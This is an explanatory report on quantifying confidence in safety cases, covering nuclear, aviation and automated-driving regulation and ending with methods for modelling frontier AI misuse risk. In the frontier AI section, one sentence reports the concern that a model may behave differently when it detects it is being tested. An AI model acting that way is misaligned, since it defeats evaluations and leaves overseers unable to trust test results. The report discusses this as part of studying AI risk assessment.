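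During operation, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without violations gradually raise belief in the claim about the software's performance. Violations trigger an extra penalty that moves some of the belief to disbelief. The researchers deliberately depart from Bayes' rule here so that a violation has an immediate effect.

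In simulated drives, belief fell when the software missed cones and recovered slowly afterwards. The formulas therefore behave as the researchers intended, but nobody has shown that the resulting beliefs are accurate. Missed cones could be identified in the simulator because it stored every cone's position, but a real car has no such record. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful if the same hidden cone stays within the field of view for several seconds.

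A more basic problem is that the method treats 0.956, the share of cones that the software found, as confidence in a claim. The same test would justify almost complete confidence that the software finds more than 90% of such cones, and almost none that it finds more than 99%.

Engineers choose the method's threshold, number of frames and penalty size beforehand, and the updates then need no further judgement. Experts must still decide whether those choices suit a real car.

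### Rating the knowledge behind a number

Analysts can also keep a single probability and rate the knowledge behind it. Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, suggest calling the uncertainty significant if at least one of these is true: the phenomena are poorly understood, the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, or the experts disagree. The uncertainty is minor only if all four factors are favourable. The analyst then checks how much an input would have to change to alter the conclusion. Inputs that are both poorly known and influential deserve the most attention.

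In the example plant, a sensor's 1% failure rate comes from maintenance records and would get a good rating. The chance that a technician miscalibrates both safety systems contributes most to the accident frequency, but it is an expert's guess. A rating would draw attention to that guess, which is easy to miss in the plant's total accident frequency.

But a rating doesn't give a regulator a way to choose between a well-supported risk of one in 10,000 and a poorly supported one of one in 100,000. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven (2019) calls food safe if the judged probabilities are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough, but somebody still has to decide what is enough in each case.

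*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such ratings instead of numerical confidence in assurance cases. Assessors start with the claims at the bottom of the argument. They mark a claim true or false only if the evidence consistently points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods behind it are sound. They may also assume a claim is true if somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. They mark all other claims "uncertain". Fixed rules then determine how the claims higher up are marked. If a step's sideclaim is not true, the claim above it is uncertain, regardless of how the subclaims are marked.

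One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. It does about as well as human experts who look at the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. Nobody has ruled this out, so the claim that the tool matches physical inspection remains uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases. Strong evidence in one branch can't hide a serious doubt in another, as it could in an average. But small doubts are no longer counted once an assessor marks a claim true, so a top-level claim that depends on 100 slightly doubtful claims can come out as true. The ratings are also expert judgements, though a second reviewer can probably check four narrow questions more easily than a single number.

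### No worse than a reference

The claim about the crack detector is comparative, since it doesn't specify how many cracks the tool or the inspectors miss. Sometimes a comparative claim follows from the design alone. Suppose engineers add a separate temperature switch to the shutdown system, and the switch can only send an additional stop signal. The new system stops the plant whenever the old one would have, so it cannot fail more often to stop the plant, however reliable the old one was. The main sideclaim is that the switch cannot interfere with the other parts. This alternative reduces the dependence on judgement most clearly, because nobody has to estimate the old failure probability. The claim doesn't cover needless shutdowns, which the switch may well make more frequent.

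More often, a comparative claim depends on data, as when driverless taxis are compared with human drivers. Tests can then show only that the new system is not worse by more than some margin. If each software release may be 10% worse than the last, the failure rate after ten releases could be 2.6 times the original. Developers can prevent this by comparing every release with the same fixed reference. Somebody also has to judge whether the reference is safe enough and whether the comparison is fair. The crack detector's case failed because its comparison was not fair.

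### Does a decision imply a probability anyway?

Some Bayesians think that probability needs no alternative, a position Flage and colleagues describe as "probability is perfect". On this view, if a probability is vague, analysts should improve the way they elicit it. Besides, the decisions people have to make seem to imply probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent an accident that costs £1 billion. An owner who wants to minimise expected costs acts as though the probability of the accident is at least one in 1,000 if they buy the safeguard, and at most one in 1,000 if they refuse.

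But the choice shows only whether the owner's probability would be above or below one in 1,000. If the evidence supports a range from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000, the safeguard isn't worth its price anywhere in that range, so nobody needs a single figure. If the range extends up to one in 100, the owner still has to choose, but the choice need not express a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being undecided between two options from considering them equally good. An owner who considered buying and not buying equally good would buy if the price fell by £1, while an undecided owner might still hesitate.

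Flage and colleagues also reply that the person who states a probability in a risk assessment is usually not the one who makes the decision. Someone who decides using their own probability of 50% knows what it is based on, but a regulator who receives that figure from an analyst does not, unless the analyst also describes the evidence.

Decision makers still need a rule for ranges that include the threshold. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes maximality, under which one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. This rule is little help here because it allows the owner either to buy the safeguard or not.

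Such freedom can also lead to bad combinations of choices. Suppose someone offers two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first wins £15 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. The second loses £10 if it happens and wins £15 if it doesn't. Together they win £5 whatever happens. A person whose probability for the event ranges from 0% to 100% may reject both, because each bet has an expected loss at some probability in that range, but no single probability would justify rejecting both. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, uses such sequences of choices to argue that probabilities should be exact. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that the argument falls short. Even Bradley, who favours imprecise probabilities, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

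A regulator can avoid some of the difficulty by comparing only the upper end of the range with the safety target. The example plant, whose accident frequency lies between zero and 0.0006 a year, would fail a limit of 0.0001 until its engineers found evidence about shared causes of failure. This rule is cautious and easy to check, and it gives the engineers a reason to look for that evidence. It can also keep a safe plant closed, so the regulator has to decide how cautious to be.

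## How do standards and regulators divide the work between probability and judgement?

Regulators usually expect a calculated failure probability for equipment that wears out or breaks. For design mistakes, including software faults, they rely mostly on prescribed methods and expert review.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains the reason in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors. Simple hardware fails mostly at random, so backup components make a system more reliable. Software fails when an input triggers a fault in its code. If the shutdown system ran three copies of one program, all three might receive the same readings and fail together.

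Three widely used standards apply this division. Each has levels that become stricter as the possible harm grows.

| Standard | Levels | Random hardware failures | Software faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (general) | 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest | Developers calculate a failure probability and compare it with the level's range | Recommended techniques for each level |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | A to E, with A the strictest | Outside its scope; the aircraft's safety assessment covers them | 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E |
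| ISO 26262 (cars) | A to D, with D the strictest | Suggested limit at level D of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours | Recommended methods for each level |

Even the hardware limits in ISO 26262 depend on judgement, because analysts determine the level by rating how badly a failure could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the driver could still control it. If two analysts differ by one step on one rating, one may assign level D and the other level C, where the suggested limit is ten times looser. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case argument, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) mentions.

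### Does following the process justify the number?

In IEC 61508, the failure range applies to a whole safety function, but developers calculate only the part from random hardware failures. In the earlier fault tree, the sensors and valves contributed 0.0004 to the shutdown system's failure probability. The total stays below 0.001 only if the software contributes less than 0.0006. If the developers have no test results, their only support for that limit is that they used the techniques for level 3.

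DO-178C avoids this step. Its software levels are not failure rates, and engineers may not use them as such in the aircraft's safety assessment. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours and a failure of the next most serious kind about once in ten million. Level A, the software level for catastrophic failures, has two more objectives than level B, and someone independent has to check 30 of its objectives rather than 18. The extra work may well make software better, but it gives no basis for calculating that failures would be 100 times rarer.

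The main evidence for DO-178C is aviation's safety record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software. Some incidents did come from faulty requirements that the software implemented, but DO-178C does not cover those. In the two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its requirements specified. The record is therefore good evidence that the process produces programs that meet their requirements, but much weaker evidence that those programs are safe. We also can't tell from the record how much of the safety is due to the 71 objectives and how much to backup systems, pilots and experienced manufacturers.

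Another defence is that the committee behind DO-178C had a sound argument in mind, even though the document doesn't state it. Rushby reconstructed the argument for one section, which covers checking the software's high-level requirements against the system's requirements. Two of the section's seven objectives establish that the software requirements are complete and correct and include nothing unnecessary. Rushby interprets some of the other five as ways to increase confidence in those two. For example, reviewers are more likely to check requirements correctly if the requirements are verifiable. His reconstruction explains why the objectives are sensible, but not how much confidence each one adds.

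Companies could test the link between level and failure probability by pooling their records. If a thousand level 3 protection systems each faced one realistic demand a year, three years without a failure would give 95% confidence that their average failure probability is below one in 1,000. The same test for level 4 would take thirty years. No such comparison seems to have been published, so Bloomfield and colleagues' complaint about missing validation remains unanswered. For software, the number attached to a level is still a target that experts expect the process to meet.

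### Britain's two lines of argument

ONR expects the safety case for a computer-based protection system to have two separate lines of argument. It does not accept compliance with a standard as sufficient.

The first is "production excellence", which means the developers must show that they followed accepted standards from the specification to the finished system, managed quality properly and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must check that it meets its specification.

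The second is "independent confidence-building". A team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably using methods the developers did not use. It analyses the code, reviews the development process and assesses the tests. If the developers used one tool to search the code for faults, the independent team should use another, because otherwise both searches would miss any faults that tool can't detect.

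If the independent team finds many faults, that is evidence that production was poor. The developers then have to correct the faults, search their process for similar errors, and repeat enough of the independent checks. Extra strength in one line may reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both have to be sound. EDF Energy (2012) published a reactor safety report that follows this approach and includes statistical testing.

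ONR highly recommends statistical testing, which uses realistic demands chosen at random. About 46,000 tests without a failure support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than one in 10,000. At ten minutes per test, they would take about 320 days. ONR still wants the case for software to rest mainly on analysis of the design and the quality of the work, with statistics as support.

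### What ONR lets operators claim

The guide links each class of system to techniques from IEC 61508 and to a limit on the failure probability that an operator can claim.

| Safety class | Expected techniques | Failure probability acceptable at first | Lowest that further evidence can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | Level 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | Level 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
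| 3 | Level 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR accepts the link that IEC 61508 makes between techniques and failure probabilities, but gives much less credit for using the techniques. In the standard, level 2 covers failure probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100. ONR initially credits an operator who has used the level 2 techniques with only one in 100, the worst figure in that range, and it also credits only the worst figure at levels 1 and 4. If the shutdown system were in a British nuclear plant and its operator claimed a failure probability below one in 1,000, ONR would expect level 4 techniques, although IEC 61508 requires only level 3.

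The limit of one in 10,000 applies to any single computer-based system. The time needed for testing probably isn't the only reason for the limit, since ten test rigs could complete the 460,000 tests needed to support a figure of one in 100,000 in less than a year. To claim that figure, the operator would also need to be more than 99.999% sure that the tests were realistic and the test oracle sound, unless another argument limited the damage if they weren't. ONR says that better software engineering could one day justify a lower limit.

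ONR also limits how far a safety case can multiply modest reliability claims together. Suppose a plant has three ordinary control systems, and each prevents nine overheatings out of ten. Multiplying the three failure probabilities gives one in 1,000, but the same software fault might disable all three. ONR would normally accept a claimed failure probability no lower than one in ten for the three together.

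For the same reason, ONR treats two computer-based protection systems with caution. At Sizewell B, the operator reached the required failure probability of one in ten million by multiplying one in 1,000 for the computer-based system by one in 10,000 for its simple hardware backup. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their probabilities in this way, so it normally expects the second system to be simple hardware. An operator who wants to use two computer-based systems has to make a special case, which includes a review of precedents and an independent assessment of shared causes of failure.

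These limits apply to cautious estimates, with 95% to 99% confidence. For a plant's overall risk model, ONR lets operators use a best estimate with 50% confidence. At that level, the same 46,000 successful tests support a failure probability of about one in 66,000. An engineer who copies a figure from one document to the other without its confidence level can be wrong by a factor of almost seven. Researchers working for ONR have recommended more guidance on modelling software faults and on using the independent checks to produce best estimates.

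The guide is advice to inspectors, not law, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

### Reducing risk further than the target

British law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator who has met a numerical target must still adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

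In the example plant, separate calibration visits would prevent the 0.0001 accidents a year that come from one technician's mistake. Over 30 years, that is about 0.003 accidents, worth £3 million if an accident costs £1 billion. The operator would have to pay for the visits if they cost less than £3 million, and probably also if they cost somewhat more, because the "grossly disproportionate" test is meant to favour safety.

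The calculation informs this decision, but the 0.0001 is an expert's guess, and no formula determines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. ONR applies the same duty to evidence. An operator that can't obtain a device's source code has to show that it made reasonable efforts to get it and that no reasonably practicable alternative exists.

### Risk figures in American nuclear regulation

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, calls its policy "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Its 1995 policy statement encouraged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment to complement its traditional engineering requirements. Regulatory Guide 1.174, revised in 2018, shows how this works when an operator wants to change a plant's licence.

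Suppose an operator wants to test a backup pump less often, and uses its model to estimate that core-damage frequency would rise from 5 to 5.05 per 100,000 reactor-years. That is an increase of one in two million per reactor-year, which the guide classes as very small because it is below one in a million. An increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 is acceptable only if the plant's total core-damage frequency is below about one in 10,000. The NRC normally does not consider larger increases.

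Keeping the increase in risk very small is not enough for approval. The change must also comply with the regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It must preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator has to monitor its effects. Even if the calculated increase in risk is very small, the NRC can refuse a change that leaves the plant too dependent on one barrier.

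The guide's emphasis on changes in risk makes some errors in the models less important. If analysts have overlooked tsunamis, the total is too low both before and after the change. The calculated increase is still right if the pump would make no difference in a tsunami, but too low if it would. The requirement for several layers of protection is partly a safeguard against such omissions.

British and American nuclear regulators both combine numbers with engineering judgement. In Britain, ONR limits the reliability that an operator can claim for software. In the United States, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 limits how much a calculated risk may rise. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so parts of the American scheme may have changed.

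### Automated driving: a number, a comparison or a judgement?

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations vehicle forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Its companion, UN Regulation No. 185, has largely the same technical content. The companion is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, and binds those that apply it, while the global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China (Inside Global Tech, 2026, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*).

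| Text | What the manufacturer has to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No unreasonable risk, and safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver | Not in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same | Adopted, but each country decides whether to use it |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | Binding since 2022 |
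| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Passed; in 2025 the government planned full implementation for late 2027 |
| UL 4600 | Acceptable safety, through a safety case | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from the limits of a system that works as designed | Voluntary standard |

A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the participating countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

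The UN rules require a safety case but no particular failure rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that it sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

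Crash statistics, including those behind Waymo's comparison, describe average drivers, so they can't by themselves show whether a driverless car drives as well as a "competent and careful" driver. Somebody has to decide how such a driver would behave, for instance how early they would brake for a child beside the road. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also recommends that a case state and justify criteria for both performance and confidence. ONR's guide gives figures for both, but the comparison with a careful driver doesn't set a level of confidence, so an assessor of a driverless car has to judge how much is enough.

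Britain's 2024 act similarly requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. The second aim is easier to check against crash records once there are enough vehicles. The act sets no failure rate. For low-speed automated vehicles, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed a safety case report with evidence about the vehicle, its testing and the company's safety management, and an argument that the evidence together is sufficient.

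The European Union comes closest to setting a number. In a footnote to its rules, it suggests one death in ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate for 2022. A manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support this figure with 95% confidence. Waymo's driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. A new manufacturer will have far fewer, so it can use the figure as a target but needs other evidence to show that its system meets it. It may also choose a different measure if it can show that doing so creates no unreasonable risk.

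The EU rules also set numerical requirements that can be tested directly. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Manufacturers have to add scenarios for other foreseeable dangers, using traffic data and expert knowledge. Experts have to judge whether the list of scenarios is complete, because track tests can only show whether a car passes the scenarios on it.

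### Voluntary standards and American rules

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but an automated car can also cause a crash when nothing has broken, for instance if its camera can't see a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such limits of the intended design. Developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about. They set their own acceptance criteria, which can be numerical.

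*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles. UL 4600 adds a safety case for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it. It prescribes topics that the argument must address without setting a required crash rate.

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, asked whether the UN draft conflicts with existing American standards. One difficulty is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, whereas "free from unreasonable risk" leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. American manufacturers also certify their own vehicles, so no authority reviews a safety case before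 sale. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may get a chapter on safety cases. It is accepting comments until July 2027.

Even where an authority reviews the case, the UN rules lack specific provisions for assessing some requirements. Britain pointed this out about Regulation No. 185 in September 2026, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

Monitoring after deployment could gradually replace some of the judgement. The European Commission has presented research on warning signs that are more common than crashes, such as following another vehicle too closely. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the data came from human drivers, and an automated car with faster reactions might follow more closely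 without crashing more often. Each warning sign therefore needs checking against crashes of automated cars.

### Machine-learned components

Several of the usual checks on software assume that engineers can write a complete specification and that reviewers can read the program. A neural network that recognises pedestrians meets neither assumption, because nobody can specify every way a pedestrian might look and reviewers can learn little from reading the network's millions of numerical settings.

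Some new cars use a single AI model for the entire driving task. In October 2026, Japan told a UN working group that such systems raise concerns because people can see little of how they reach decisions, may be unable to reproduce their behaviour and have trouble finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems before discussing special requirements. The Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run a management system for AI, covering data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. This would avoid special tests for each product and new approval for each updated model.

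The Dutch proposal extends the process-based approach to the components for which there is the least evidence to support it. DO-178C is backed by decades of safe flights, but learned driving software has no comparable record. Updating a model without new approval is also risky if the update can make it worse in situations that nobody retested. Another UN group is drafting a reference document. According to the group's agenda on GlobalAutoRegs, the document treats data as a safety-relevant part of the engineering and covers confidence based on several sources of evidence.

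ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, gives carmakers more detailed guidance on AI. Carmakers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, control the quality of the component's data, test the component, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification is voluntary and sets no general accuracy or failure rate that would make a component safe.

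Aviation regulators are also adapting their process-based approach. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on "learning assurance", under which developers have to show that their data are suitable, that they controlled the training process and that the model works on inputs it was not trained on. In its roadmap of the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. Each time a model learned something new in service, the count of failure-free tests would have to restart.

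In a 2024 joint paper on AI, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators advise developers to consider the consequences of the AI failing and how much it can do without human approval. A model that suggests which pump to inspect therefore needs much less evidence than one that can shut down a reactor or keep it running.

Statistical testing does not require anyone to understand the program. If a fixed neural network in a protection system handled 46,000 realistic, independent demands without a failure, the result would support a failure probability of one in 10,000 just as well as it would for conventional software. Under ONR's approach, the operator probably still could not claim that probability, because the safety case has to rest mainly on the system's design and development, with statistics only as support.

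## Can the risk from a general-purpose AI model be given a probability?

A neural network in a protection system performs one task, and engineers can describe the demands it will meet. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant, receives many kinds of requests, including some for help with cyberattacks. To estimate the probability that the shutdown system would fail, engineers needed a record of its behaviour, a version that stayed the same and tests that resembled real use. All three are hard to get for a general-purpose model.

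The worst accidents people fear from general-purpose AI models have not happened, so nobody can count them. Smaller harms have happened, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that few data link them directly to AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect that as attackers work AI into their operations in ways outsiders can't see, it will get harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it.

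New versions also appear often, and each one restarts the count of failure-free use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying it beforehand. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

Random tests also provide little evidence about the risk from people who are looking for a weakness. Suppose a safeguard fails on one harmful request in a million. Three thousand random tests would have about a 0.3% chance of revealing this, but an attacker who finds wording that works can use it every time and tell others. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a concern raised at the expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues held. If it does, passing any number of tests is no evidence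 of how it will behave in use.

### Seven components, each at 99.3%

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried to calculate confidence in a safety case for such a model. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) They used a published template for a case about cyber misuse. The template is for arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm, because it would not help attackers carry out known kinds of attack and poses no risk of new kinds.

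Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the second part relies on monitoring after release. One of its claims is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this, including one about how quickly the monitoring would detect the attack. Each subclaim needs evidence and a sideclaim, and another sideclaim connects the three subclaims to the seven-day limit. The claim therefore depends on seven components, all of which have to hold.

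For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence made the three subclaims 60%, 90% and 80% likely, and also gave each sideclaim a probability. Multiplying all seven confidences gave 20% for the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts gave no confidence at all. They then asked how good the components would have to be for 95% overall, if all seven were equally good:

Product of the confidences: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

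Sum of the doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 99.29%

Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% for any of these components, because they involve complicated social and technical questions and future events. The zero-failure formula supports this view, since showing with 95% confidence that such claims are right 99.3% of the time would take about 410 earlier claims, all correct. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of the case. If a case had 370 components, the average Diemert and Weber found in published cases, and they were independent and all had to hold, each would need a probability of 99.986%.

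These figures depend on the two rules of combination, which Bloomfield and Rushby have since given up for general use. The table shows how much the requirement for the seven-day claim changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Confidence each component needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|
| The doubts never overlap | 99.29% |
| The components are independent | 99.27% |
| Two independent arguments support the claim, each with seven independent components | 96.4% |
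| All seven doubts have one shared cause | 95% |

A weighted average would be even more lenient, but it doesn't fit this argument because one false subclaim is enough to break the seven-day limit. A second independent argument would help most, as Barrett and colleagues mention. Even then, 96.4% would be hard to justify by judgement about attacks that don't exist yet.

If some doubt remains about whether the monitoring would notice a new kind of attack in time, Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires the developer to assess the resulting risk before accepting the doubt. But the developer chose monitoring because nobody could foresee such attacks, so nobody can say how likely or harmful they are. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack the monitoring missed, but this would need its own safety case.

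They still recommend assessing confidence, because doing so improves the case even when the final number is poor. They also suggest replacing the absolute claim with a probabilistic one, for example that the chance of harm above a certain number of dollars or lives is no more than a certain percentage. Supporting such a claim requires someone to model the risk itself.

### Bands for every hazard

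*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fault trees and event trees of nuclear engineering, which divide a plant into pumps, valves and sensors with known failure rates. A neural network has no such parts, and an AI system may find ways to cause harm that nobody included in the trees.

Their assessors therefore work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, and from possible harms back to the features. For each path they choose a severity band and a likelihood band, and record their evidence and assumptions. The result is a report card of risk levels.

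The bands cover orders of magnitude, since precise figures would need failure records that don't exist. For the likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the assessors put these three factors at 5% to 50%, 1% to 10%, and 0.1% to 1%, the product lies anywhere between 5 in 10 million and 5 in 10,000, a 1,000-fold range. The extremes are unlikely if the three errors are independent. But if every value within a band is also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the central 90% interval still spans a factor of nearly 50. Assessors can use such a result to tell a serious risk from a negligible one, but not to decide whether a model meets a limit that falls inside the range.

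### One scenario at a time

The method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues published in December 2025 asks a narrower question. It takes one misuse scenario, estimates the damage without AI, and then asks experts how much a model of a given ability would change each part. For cyberattacks, the parts combine like this:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

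Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The damage is then $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by a quarter, the damage would rise to about $122 million, or about 2.4 (1.25⁴) times as much. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction.

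The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into the victim's network and then running malicious code there. Experts estimate each probability assuming the previous step succeeded.

The figures without AI come from incident reports, case studies and other published data, and an expert reviews them. To test whether this review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer.

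The connection to AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. An expert might have to judge how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware with the help of a model that can solve a particular task but nothing harder. The experts give their ranges using the IDEA protocol.

A program then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible yearly damage. The final result could be stated as the chance that a model with a certain score causes more than a given dollar amount of damage per year.

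### What nine cyber scenarios showed

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to make estimates, all for a single scenario in which a criminal group attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Language models playing the part of experts estimated AI's effect in the other eight scenarios.

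In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. The increases came from more attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

The uncertainty was very large. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates implied a much bigger increase in damage than the language models' estimates did, in places more than ten times as big. At least three-quarters of the simulated results based on the human experts' estimates were below the average, because a few very high results had pulled it up. The experts' distributions had longer tails for more capable hypothetical models.

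Some of the answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a top state and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. The language models had reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, and this alone can lower an average. For unbounded quantities such as damage, the program calculates the mean as

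(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $20 million, the mean is about $4.8 million. Narrowing the range to between $1 million and $3 million lowers the mean to $2 million, even though the most likely value is the same and nobody has given a reason why the worst attacks would do less damage. The apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios therefore comes partly from how the estimators stated their uncertainty.

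Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can say which ones are wrong.

### What a number adds

The best reason to quantify the risk is that it makes errors and disagreements easier to locate. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to refute. If a model predicts ten times more damage and damage doesn't rise that much in the following years, something in the model was wrong, and its developers can look for the faulty estimate. Two experts who disagree about the total can also check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success.

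In practice, only large errors would be noticeable. Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and victims often keep attacks secret. Cybercrime also changes from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The record could probably be used to refute a predicted tenfold increase, but hardly a predicted increase of 20%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which concerns the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have no similar past events on which to base a probability, and no theory from which to derive one. Asteroid impacts are partly covered by theory, because physics and thousands of small impacts allow an estimate for large ones. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have only their own judgement.

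These judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. If they forecast the same events, around 100,000 forecasts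 would be enough, but nobody has a record that long either.

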